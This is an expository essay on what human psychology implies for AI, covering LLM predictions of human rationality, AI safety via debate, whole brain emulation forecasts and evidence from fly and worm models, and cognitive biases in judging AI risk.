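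Language models can overestimate how rational people are, even though they are trained on a great deal of writing about human error. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They compared the predictions with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

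When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with those choices, so they were useful, but they greatly overestimated how much people calculate. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's actual choices.

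They then tested the reverse problem, reward inference. Models saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, someone who chooses that sweet over two others together probably likes it more than someone who chooses it over just one other. The correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and people's was 0.97, and both closely followed a model that treats the chooser as noisily rational.

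People often interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are, and language models do the same, which makes the error hard to catch. If an assistant mistakes a customer's impulse purchase for a settled preference, a person checking its work may find that interpretation natural. But people don't always reason this way. Those who watched Alice walk to the donut shop thought of temptation, which nothing in the choices between sweets suggested.

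Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and more capable models may predict people more accurately. Within their study, however, the stronger models predicted more rational behavior than the weaker ones did. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models simulating people in business experiments also seemed more rational than real participants on average. In one forecasting task, the models came closer to the ideal when conditions were stable and people overreacted to new information, but people came closer when conditions were unstable and a strong reaction was right. In the unstable conditions, the ideal was 0.94 on a scale of how strongly a forecaster reacts, while people averaged 0.89 and GPT-4 averaged 0.33.

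This is consistent with the evidence that models show anchoring and other biases. How a model answers a question about a marketing budget is separate from what it predicts a person will choose, and a developer has to test both.

### Should AI safety recruit psychologists?

In 2017 the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that people working on AI safety had neglected psychology and cognitive science. Many of them wanted machines to learn human values, but had no good account of what human values are or how the brain represents them. He thought research on how people form and revise their concepts could also help, since a machine might have to preserve a goal while its understanding of the world changed.

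Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made a more practical case in 2019. They considered a proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. The method works only if honest arguments tend to win. If judges favour arguments that sound confident or familiar, training will produce systems that are good at making them. Irving and Askell proposed running debates with people in place of the machines to find out which rules and judges lead to the truth, and they wanted social scientists to design the experiments. Language models can now play the debaters, but finding out how well people judge them still requires studying people.

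Cognitive scientists have begun to take up the subject. *The cognitive science of AI alignment*, in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, notes that AI agents now do hours of software work on their own. It describes making such systems act on human values as urgent and poorly understood.

Critics of recruiting psychologists have mostly worried about precision. Everyone has a mind, so everyone has theories about psychology, and many of them are badly wrong. These critics argue that training in psychology doesn't teach the exactness that AI safety needs, and that researchers should learn mathematics first. One reply is that a degree in cognitive science can consist largely of mathematics, computer science and AI. Research on reward inference supports that reply. Evans and his colleagues turned a formula for impatience from psychology and economics into a program that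 gives exact probabilities.

The replication record is a better reason for caution. A machine that corrects for a bias people don't have will override what they want. If it wrongly treats their dislike of risk as exaggerated, for example, it will put their savings into riskier investments than they would accept. Designers should therefore require stronger evidence for a bias before a machine acts on it than a psychologist needs to suggest an experiment.

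Another worry is that psychology tempts people into false analogies. Someone who thinks of an AI as a child may expect it to grow up kind if its developers treat it well, and may feel that difficult technical work is unnecessary. Yudkowsky's argument about the range of possible minds gives good grounds for that worry when the claim is about how the machine will think. But research on whether raters prefer flattery, or whether judges can spot a bad argument, involves no analogy because its subjects are human.

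Developers may benefit most from recruiting people who can run careful experiments on raters. For instance, to find out why raters favour agreement, a developer could have half of them rate responses to their own questions and the other half rate the same responses without having asked the questions. If the second group prefers correction more often, having people rate responses to other people's questions would reduce the bias before training begins.

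## Human psychology and speculation about emulated brains

Comparing an AI to a child or an employee can mislead because a trained machine needn't think as we do. Comparing a whole brain emulation to a person should be much safer, since an accurate emulation, or "em", would have the memories, habits and biases of the person whose brain it copies. Nobody has made one, but people have used research on humans to make unusually detailed forecasts about ems.

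### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the usual plan, which has three steps, starting with a scan of the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope, which destroys the original. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford mostly agreed that the scan would have to distinguish blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain contains roughly 10²¹ such blocks.

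Next, software would trace each neuron through the images from slice to slice and find the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. It would also have to estimate what the images don't show directly, such as each synapse's strength.

Finally, a computer would simulate the brain, along with enough of a body and surroundings to give it something to sense and control. At each moment the computer would calculate

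x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

where x is the state of the brain, I is the input from the senses and O is the output to the muscles. The rule f describes how neurons and synapses change. A model with a different rule might produce the same output, but Sandberg and Bostrom call it an emulation only if it also works the same way inside.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up a memory. An accurate emulation would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

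Engineers could emulate a brain without knowing much psychology. They would need to know how each part of the brain responds to its neighbours, but not why the parts together make people anchor on irrelevant numbers. Research on human cognition would mainly help them predict what the emulation will do and check that it matches the original. Anchoring would be a poor check by itself, since language models anchor too. Knowledge that only the original person had would be more convincing evidence.

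Brain emulation could fail if details too small to scan matter. A program that imitates an old computer can copy the bits and ignore the electric currents behind them, because small variations in current don't change the bits. In turbulent air, however, small disturbances grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brains are more like computers in this respect. Most of the workshop's experts thought that a model would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them.

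### From findings about people to forecasts about ems

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulated human brains, or "ems", will arrive in about a century, before anyone builds equally capable AI by other means, and that they will keep human psychology. He combines findings about how people work and live with economics to predict what will happen once minds can be copied. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a company that needs a thousand programmers and could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. Other companies could do the same, so wages would fall until they barely covered the cost of running an em. Employers would then be under heavy pressure to get as much work as possible from each computer.

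Hanson bases one of his predictions on studies of mental fatigue. He reports that people's mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so an hour of work requires about six minutes of rest. He predicts that many em tasks, and many of the short-lived copies he calls "spurs", will last about an hour.

Replacing a tired em with a fresh copy can get more work from the same computer. Over an hour, an em's performance falls from 100% to 94% and averages 97%. An em that works for 60 minutes and rests for 6 does 58.2 minutes' worth of work in 66 minutes of computing, which is 88%. A series of copies that each stop after an hour gets 97%, or about 10% more work.

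But this doesn't explain why copies should last an hour, since ten-minute copies would be even fresher. The answer must depend on how long it takes to tell each copy what to do. If that takes c minutes, the best working time L is the one that maximises

(L − 0.0005L²) / (L + c)

With two minutes of briefing, the best length is about 61 minutes, close to Hanson's prediction. With ten, it is about 132 minutes. So the forecast depends heavily on the briefing time, which we can't learn from research on fatigue. What a copy has learned is also lost when it ends. Hanson points out that workers in many jobs gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers, so spurs would suit only some kinds of work.

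Hanson bases a second prediction on the ages at which artists do their best work. In research he cites, painters who work by trial and error peak at about 46–52, while those who start from a clear idea peak at 24–34. The corresponding ages for film directors are 45–63 and 27–43. Hanson concludes that the vast majority of working ems will be near their most productive age, counting age by the years they have experienced. An employer could save a copy of an emulated painter at 48 and restart it whenever there was work, instead of keeping one past its peak.

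This is plausible if artists decline because they get stuck in their habits, since an em would get stuck too. If they decline because their brains age, an em might not decline, because its programmers could leave ageing out of the simulation. We can't tell from the ages alone which explanation is right.

Hanson isn't very confident about the details. He expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall. Slate Star Codex objects that he often assumes competition will lead to the most efficient arrangement. The same kind of reasoning led the engineer John Watkins to predict in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

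### Which people would employers copy?

In his Econlib review of the book, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted for the sake of argument that ems would be accurate copies but still rejected much of the forecast. Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how people usually behave, yet he also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. Caplan expects them to choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. In a later Econlib piece, he called it "silly" to talk about such ems' love lives or religion.

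Selection can certainly make averages misleading. Suppose employers choose people only for their productivity, and the chosen few are s standard deviations more productive than average. If productivity has a correlation of ρ with docility, and both follow a bell curve, then

average docility of the chosen = ρ × s

again in standard deviations. With s = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the average is 1.5, so the typical em is more docile than about 93% of people. With ρ = −0.3, the typical em is less docile than about 93% of people. Even a modest correlation has a large effect when selection is this strong, and the direction depends on whether the most productive people tend to be obedient or stubborn. Caplan's forecast follows more directly if employers select for docility itself.

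Hanson relies on selection too, so he can't dismiss it. He expects ems to be relaxed about being deleted, partly because people who feel that way are the ones who will volunteer to be copied for short jobs. He and Caplan disagree about which traits employers would favour.

In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, an exchange between Hanson and Caplan, Hanson says the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. He was answering a different objection, that owners might use pain to make ems work, and he argued that such people are not motivated by threats of pain. His reply also bears on selection, since top scientists and executives are not typical workers, yet many have strong opinions and full personal lives. Caplan answered that those people are free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly.

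One example doesn't show that fear works best, and Caplan gives little evidence that docile people would be the most useful in jobs that need initiative. Still, his objection seriously weakens any forecast based on the average of ordinary people. It applies less to the forecast about artists' ages, because that research concerns successful artists.

Selection also can't produce a trait nobody has. Everyone needs sleep, so an employer couldn't find a programmer who doesn't need it. But about 15% of the undergraduates in the original Linda experiment got the problem right, so an employer who cared about probability could copy only people like them. Findings that hold for almost everyone are therefore a safer basis for forecasts about ems than averages over people who differ a lot.

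### What no human study has sampled

Even a perfect copy of a well-studied person would live in conditions that no psychologist has studied. Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists ways digital minds could escape human limits. They might run on faster hardware, improve their own algorithms, add new mental modules, change their motives, copy themselves and transfer skills to each other. Sotala adds that they might also avoid human biases.

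An emulated brain, or em, could run much faster than a biological one. If its virtual surroundings ran equally fast, it might not notice, but it would still have to deal with the slower physical world. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three hours while it waited ten seconds for a person to reply.

Speed also makes findings about impatience ambiguous. In the formula that Evans and colleagues used, someone with k = 1 values $110 tomorrow at $55 today. For the fast em, tomorrow is 1,000 experienced days away, so the same formula gives about 11 cents if delay is measured in experienced days and $55 if it is measured in calendar days. Studies of people can't show which measure is right, because people experience one day per calendar day. How ems would save, invest and keep promises depends heavily on the answer.

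Small risks would add up faster too. Hanson hopes that ems will leave humans' property alone, much as workers today don't rob the retired. Caplan replies that ems might live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing the property, the chance that it would be seized within 100 generations would be about 40%.

Copying could change how well groups think. If a hundred people make independent errors when they estimate something, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth. Copies of one person would tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of an average over n copies is

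σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the typical error of a single copy. With ρ = 0.9, averaging a hundred copies reduces the error by only about 5%. Research on human groups, whose members differ, would therefore be a poor guide to a committee of copies. Identical twins are the nearest human equivalent, but they don't share memories.

Engineers might also edit ems. Tom West, a reader who commented on Caplan's review, thought that anyone who could emulate a brain would know enough to remove its self-awareness and keep its intellect. Hanson replied that we know of no part responsible for self-awareness that can be removed while the rest keeps working. The plan for emulation supports his reply because it requires little understanding of the whole brain. But West also pointed out that researchers would have an endless supply of copies to experiment on. If they were willing to use them, trial and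 error could lead to useful changes even without a good theory. Human psychology would then describe the first ems better than later ones.

Finally, every study of human cognition has involved people with bodies. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a simulation needs only the brain and some parts of the body. Hunger, hormones and illness affect people's moods and motives, but an em would never need food or fall ill. If some of the fatigue in Hanson's sources comes from the body, even his figure of 0.1% per minute could be wrong for ems.

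### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers are trying to emulate much smaller brains first. The worm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 300 neurons, and scientists published its first wiring diagram in 1986. Real worms can learn to approach smells they associate with food. Zanichelli and colleagues report that OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling, but that learning is still a goal. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons in detail and moves its virtual body in a realistic zigzag towards attractive chemicals.

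Progress has been slow partly because a wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out a lot. When researchers measured signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, the signals often didn't go where the wiring suggested. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses, and the worm models leave out many of these chemical signals.

Scientists now have complete connectomes of the fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, a team led by Philip Shiu published a model of a whole fly brain. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the model was simple. The researchers gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Even so, the model predicted parts of the fly's feeding and grooming behaviour, which is good evidence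 that the wiring matters.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected a model of this kind to a virtual body. The model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, although its own *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the work a first step. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon had admitted that the visual system barely affected the fly's behavior and that its engineers had chosen some links between brain and body by hand.

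The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made a more basic objection in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. He said that a random network connected to the same virtual body might also make it walk. If so, the walking would be evidence about the body and the links to it more than about the brain model. Comparing the fly's real wiring with scrambled wiring would help test this. Shiu agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly.

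After Janelia and Google released a connectome of a male fly that included the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, people online made virtual flies play video games. Mineault examined several of these demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The virtual fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber, for example, had been trained heavily on one track and couldn't play others. He says building a working loop from the senses through an intact connectome to movement is still a research problem.

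None of these models reproduces something that the original animal had learned. Startbase notes that the brain model behind Eon's fly can't learn, because its synapses don't change with experience. That is a serious gap for ems, since Hanson's employers would be paying for a programmer's skills. Flies could provide a good test, because they remember bad experiences, and even genetically identical flies differ in habits such as a preference for turning left or right. A successful emulation of a fly that preferred to turn left should have the same preference. Even that would leave doubts about people, because fly brains rely heavily on wiring that flies share, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning.

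Zebrafish larvae may provide the next important evidence. Researchers recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours and plan to release a connectome of the same fish. They will then be able to check whether a model built from the fish's wiring predicts the recorded activity.

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, or about $100–300 per neuron. Better AI has since reduced the need for checking so much that Zanichelli and colleagues expect checking to cost about the same as imaging. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, but past projects give reason for doubt. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005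 to simulate a rodent brain, and Europe's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with a budget of about €1 billion. The two projects produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals proved harder than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted in late 2024. Of the respondents, 33 were experts on the physical traces of memory and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. Respondents disagreed about how much detail someone would need to read a memory.

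Respondents then considered a brain that technicians had preserved almost perfectly. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could in theory use its structure, along with recordings from other members of the species, to make an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory. The median rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded the individual's brain cells during its life.

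The median answer to a related question, whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, was 41%. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people gave an answer near the median. Respondents also tended to think that other neuroscientists agreed with them.

They gave these median dates for the first emulation of each species:

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
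|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are rough, partly because respondents had to choose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group responded to the invitation. It mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't particularly attract emulation enthusiasts, but the sample may still be unrepresentative. Some people involved in the field expect faster progress. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

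### If trained AI comes first

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other AI can do most human work. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned in 2008 that AI might overtake emulation, and it now seems to have done so. Trained AI systems do hours of skilled software work on their own, while nobody has produced a faithful emulation of a worm. AI is also speeding up brain mapping, so emulation may arrive earlier than the survey's dates, but it is unlikely to overtake AI when emulation researchers depend on AI themselves.

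Ems would also be expensive workers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15–30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same amount, a brain with 86 billion of them would need about 1.3–2.6 million gigabytes. The largest AI chips they mention hold 288 gigabytes each, so one em would fill roughly 4,500 to 9,000 chips, far more than companies use to run a copy of a language model. Better hardware would make both ems and the AI systems they would compete with cheaper.

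Some of Hanson's economics still applies to trained AI, because it depends on whether workers can be copied, not on whether they think like people. Companies can already run thousands of copies of one language model and end each when its task is done. If such copies can replace human workers cheaply, wages could come under the pressure he describes. His predictions about breaks and peak ages don't carry over, because language models aren't scanned from people, who tire and age. The parts of the book that rely most on human psychology are therefore the least relevant to trained AI.

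Researchers could still use emulation to study diseases and to test theories of memory on a brain that they can pause and restart. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the hope that ems could supply a lot of trustworthy human thinking while people develop more powerful AI. Anyone who tried this would need to know a lot about the scanned person's biases, since a thousand copies could all make the same mistake and take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

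## Whether building minds and improving human reasoning inform each other

People who build or forecast artificial minds have to watch for their own biases, and anyone who took advice from emulated brains would also have to watch for biases in that advice. Members of the rationality community have also argued that trying to build a mind teaches people how to use their own.

### What programmers learn about thought

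In 2006 Yudkowsky compared rationality to a martial art. He thought anyone with a brain can learn to use it better by training against the errors that human brains share, just as anyone with a hand can learn to make a fist. He wrote that he had learned what he knew of this art by working on artificial general intelligence, a machine that could reason about any subject as people can. Words like "insight" and "common sense" don't help much in building such a machine, because they aren't instructions it can carry out.

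For example, people use their visual cortex to picture an apple upside down. A programmer who stores the word "apple" in a computer will find that the computer can't picture anything. But people knew about apples long before they knew they had a visual cortex, so it is easy to think that knowing the word is enough. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from their 2008 argument about how quickly AI could improve itself. In one of them, Yudkowsky calls the word a lever. People notice the lever but can't observe the machinery it moves, so they give it too much credit.

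He thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had made this mistake. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to increase human intelligence, partly by making it easier to edit text. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20% would turn out to be 2%, because a word processor doesn't help the writer think of good arguments. Hanson asked whether computers had really made office workers only 10% more productive, as another of Yudkowsky's posts suggested. Whatever the right figure is, the idea of a lever is useful to people who give advice, because advice such as "be more creative" works only if the listener's brain can already do it.

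Yudkowsky conceded in 2006 that knowing how to design a mind is of limited help in using one. A designer can choose a mind's machinery, but a person has to learn to use a brain that can't be rewired, and some of that brain's machinery helps people justify falsehoods. He compared deriving practical advice from the science of rationality to inventing a martial art from physics, game theory and anatomy. It is also harder to tell whether rationality training has worked, because it has no test as clear as a martial arts student breaking a board.

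Bayes' rule illustrates the gap between building minds and improving human reasoning. A programmer can make a machine apply the rule with one line of code, but most of the gynaecologists who saw the mammogram problem needed the statistics expressed as natural frequencies to solve it, and that remedy came from research on people.

Yudkowsky's argument has also weakened because developers now train minds instead of programming them. A developer can ask a language model in plain English to look for evidence against its guess, and the model will often do so because it acquired the necessary mechanisms in training. The developer doesn't have to know what those mechanisms are.

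Still, ideas about machines have helped to explain people. For example, psychologists used bounded optimality to explain anchoring, in which people stop adjusting their estimates too soon. This improved the theory of human reasoning, but the explanation doesn't by itself get people to adjust further.

### Is there a simple theory of good reasoning?

Designing a machine can teach people about good reasoning only if some principles apply to both brains and machines. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that there was a simple theory of such principles. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view he was questioning.

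Ngo explained realism about rationality by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, but no simple equation gives an organism's fitness, because fitness depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Realists expect good reasoning to be more like momentum. They tend to think there is one ideal way to make decisions, and that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief.

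Ngo thought reasoning was more like fitness, because intelligence is messy in people, animals and neural networks. A friend told him that nobody could just accept a contradiction in their moral views, and that such a contradiction would break the thinking of a much more intelligent version of Ngo. Ngo replied that there might be no single correct way to make a more intelligent version of him.

Abram Demski, who worked on theories of ideal reasoning, agreed that rationality was closer to fitness. He thought the theories could still be useful, because the theory of evolution explains a great deal about animals even though biologists can't calculate fitness exactly either. He also said that much of his field's work was about reasoners with limited computing power rather than perfect ones.

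Demski gave the example of gambling, where people can often, but not always, choose well by picking the bet with the highest expected value. Suppose you can repeatedly bet any share of your money at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result, but your chance of having any money left after ten bets is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With Kelly betting, you instead bet 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of your money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run. Maximizing expected value was a good starting point, even though it needed correcting.

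Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the important question was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on. A programmer who writes x + y can ignore how the computer adds numbers, so programmers can build many layers of software on top of addition. Less precise theories support only conclusions close to them. The theory of evolution, for example, implies that overusing antibiotics produces resistant bacteria. *Something like realism about rationality* reconstructs his argument as the claim that theories of rationality will stay imprecise, that real AI systems are at least two levels above them, and that it is very hard to build that far up from an imprecise theory.

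This objection is stronger against using the theories to build AI than against using them to improve human reasoning. Someone wondering what a positive medical test means, for example, can apply Bayes' rule almost directly.

Other readers argued about whether a messy mind could have a simple theory. One pointed out that better algorithms are often more complicated. The usual way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, while far more intricate methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4. But all of them compute the same product, which is easy to define. Similarly, probability theory could be a simple standard for judging beliefs even if every practical way of forming good beliefs is messy. Studying the standard would help people recognise errors, but they would need psychology to find a method that a brain can use.

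Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view close to the one he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free" and concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI alignment, and vice versa. If he is right, research on people is more relevant to AI than he previously thought. The best evidence for his new view would be a principle from one field that solved a problem in another.

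### Biases in judging AI and the far future

Research on human reasoning applies to the people who design machines and forecast their effects, even if designing machines teaches people nothing about their own reasoning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applied the heuristics-and-biases research to people who assess dangers such as advanced AI. One such bias is scope neglect, the tendency to ignore the size of what is at stake. When researchers asked people how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In another study, people would pay only four times as much to remove a fatal risk in drinking water when the risk was 600 times as large.

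People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Yudkowsky warned that detailed reassurances can mislead people as much as detailed prophecies, because a reassurance that relies on several safeguards can fail if any one of them does.

He also used himself as an example. He had once expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology, so he hadn't worried about it at all. This fits experiments in which people who learned that a technology was riskier also thought it was less useful, although they had been told nothing about its usefulness. He had also once given a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025. He later called this "complete gibberish" because he had no basis for such a precise forecast, a criticism that would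 be fair even if the forecast had come true.

In a 2008 post, Hanson described a bias that he thought particularly affected forecasts of the distant future. He relied on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or socially remote. He inferred that people too readily expect a global conflict with a united, alien enemy, and that they neglect the possibility of trillions of quirky future creatures who live in varied cultures, mostly get along and enjoy simple pleasures.

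Yudkowsky objected that a bias towards one detailed scenario isn't evidence for its exact opposite. If a scenario has three independent features, each with a 50% chance of being right, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are right and a 12.5% chance that all three are wrong. In the remaining 75% of cases, some are right and some are wrong. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding details that fit a scenario, however many it already has. That is a reason to doubt the whole scenario, but it doesn't make the opposite one likely.

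The psychology behind Hanson's post has since become much less secure. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested the theory on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants chose between descriptions of everyday actions in terms of their purpose or their concrete steps. They could describe locking a door, for example, as securing the house or as putting a key in the lock. The results, in standard deviations, were:

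| Type of distance | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | no direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |

With an effect of 0.92, a typical person thinking about the distant future would think more abstractly than about 82% of people thinking about the near future. With an effect of 0.08, that falls to about 53%. The negative social result disappeared when the researchers adjusted for some descriptions sounding more positive than others. They didn't test whether distance makes people overconfident, which is closer to Hanson's claim, but they found little of the effect that was supposed to cause the overconfidence.

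A 2015 meta-analysis of construal level theory found a medium-sized effect, but when other researchers reanalysed the data and corrected for publication bias, they estimated an effect near zero. Older meta-analyses may therefore be an unreliable guide to which biases matter for AI.

Critch (2024), in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, relied partly on meta-analyses of this kind. The post is a passage that he had cut from a 2018 draft of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Knowing that many psychology experiments had failed to replicate, he chose five biases that he thought were reliable:

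- Illusion of control: developers may overestimate their ability to control a system.
- Scope insensitivity: they may misjudge a risk because they ignore its size.
- Escalation of commitment: they may keep working on a dangerous design instead of switching to a safer one.
- Mere exposure: they may come to like a system, and so trust it, because they see it every day.
- Optimism bias: they may think that their own system is safer than other people's.

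The evidence for mere exposure includes a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, and the evidence for the illusion of control includes a 1996 meta-analysis of 53. Large replications like Calderon and colleagues' would be more convincing than these meta-analyses. Critch also cites research in which software teams escalated their commitment to failing projects. This research is closer to AI development than most laboratory studies are.

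A prospective coauthor had asked Critch to remove the passage because academic AI researchers wouldn't know enough cognitive science. The coauthor left the project anyway, and Critch came to think he should have put the passage back. He recalls that in 2018 academics were reluctant to acknowledge that AI might threaten humanity's survival, for fear of looking weird. One reader of the post said it had left out the most important bias, motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they want to believe.

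In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang extend Yudkowsky's list to AI developers, policymakers and the public. They note that the same bias can lead people to overestimate AI's danger if they keep seeing headlines about disaster, or to underestimate it if they keep seeing companies' assurances. They chose biases that seemed relevant to AI, and they suggest experiments to test whether those biases affect decisions about AI as predicted.

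### Does knowing about a bias reduce it?

In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people judged whether a city should have foreseen a flood and taken precautions. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% still thought so. Warnings about anchoring have also had little or no effect, and people usually deny that the anchor influenced them.

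Practice with feedback works better. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Only 2% of the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 34% did. After people saw their scores and heard an explanation of the problem, the figure fell to 19% on new questions, so the training removed about half of the excess errors.

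Even experts on a bias can fail to correct for it. Kahneman once led a team writing a textbook on judgment and decision-making, and its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. His knowledge of the bias then led him to ask a colleague how long similar teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed at least seven years. The team carried on as before, and the book took eight years.

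Knowing about biases can also do harm. In a study of arguments about gun control and affirmative action, people who knew more about politics were more biased in judging evidence, presumably because they could find more faults in arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky therefore warned that someone who learns a list of biases and looks for them only in opponents becomes slower to change their mind. He tried to give people this warning before discussing overconfidence with them.

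Changing how people make decisions may be easier than ridding them of bias. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest giving each policymaker the options in a different random order, so that no option gains an advantage across the group from being listed first. They also suggest that AI teams write down many possible risks before choosing which to work on. Neither remedy requires people to notice their own biases. Similarly, some organisations in the rationality community have graders assess applicants' work samples without knowing whose they are.

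### Domain knowledge or general thinking skill?

Some critics think that people who work on AI need knowledge of AI far more than training in how to think. One argued on LessWrong that anyone who has mastered the subject must already use their intelligence fairly well. Someone with practical experience of AI should also make fewer false assumptions about it than someone who only theorises about its dangers. The critic added that if AI safety raises philosophical questions, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics.

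Another member replied that very intelligent people often don't examine their own thinking. AI researchers, for example, have a motive to dismiss the dangers, because accepting them would mean that their work might be harmful. The critic answered that safety researchers have a motive to believe in the dangers, since otherwise they would be working on a problem that doesn't exist. Both motives are plausible, so we can't use either to judge how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky himself advised people to look for factual errors in an argument before diagnosing its author, and said that nobody could use psychology to work out how quickly a machine's intelligence would increase.

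Research on expertise gives the critics some support. Chess masters' memory for positions depends heavily on their knowledge of chess. They can remember most of a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but they do little better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random.

People also often fail to apply what they have learned in one subject to another. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people thought of this unaided, and about 30% did after reading a story about a general who split up an army so that it could reach a fortress by several roads. When the researchers suggested using the story, about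 75% succeeded. Many people could use the idea but hadn't noticed that it applied, much like the doctoral students who got the Linda problem wrong.

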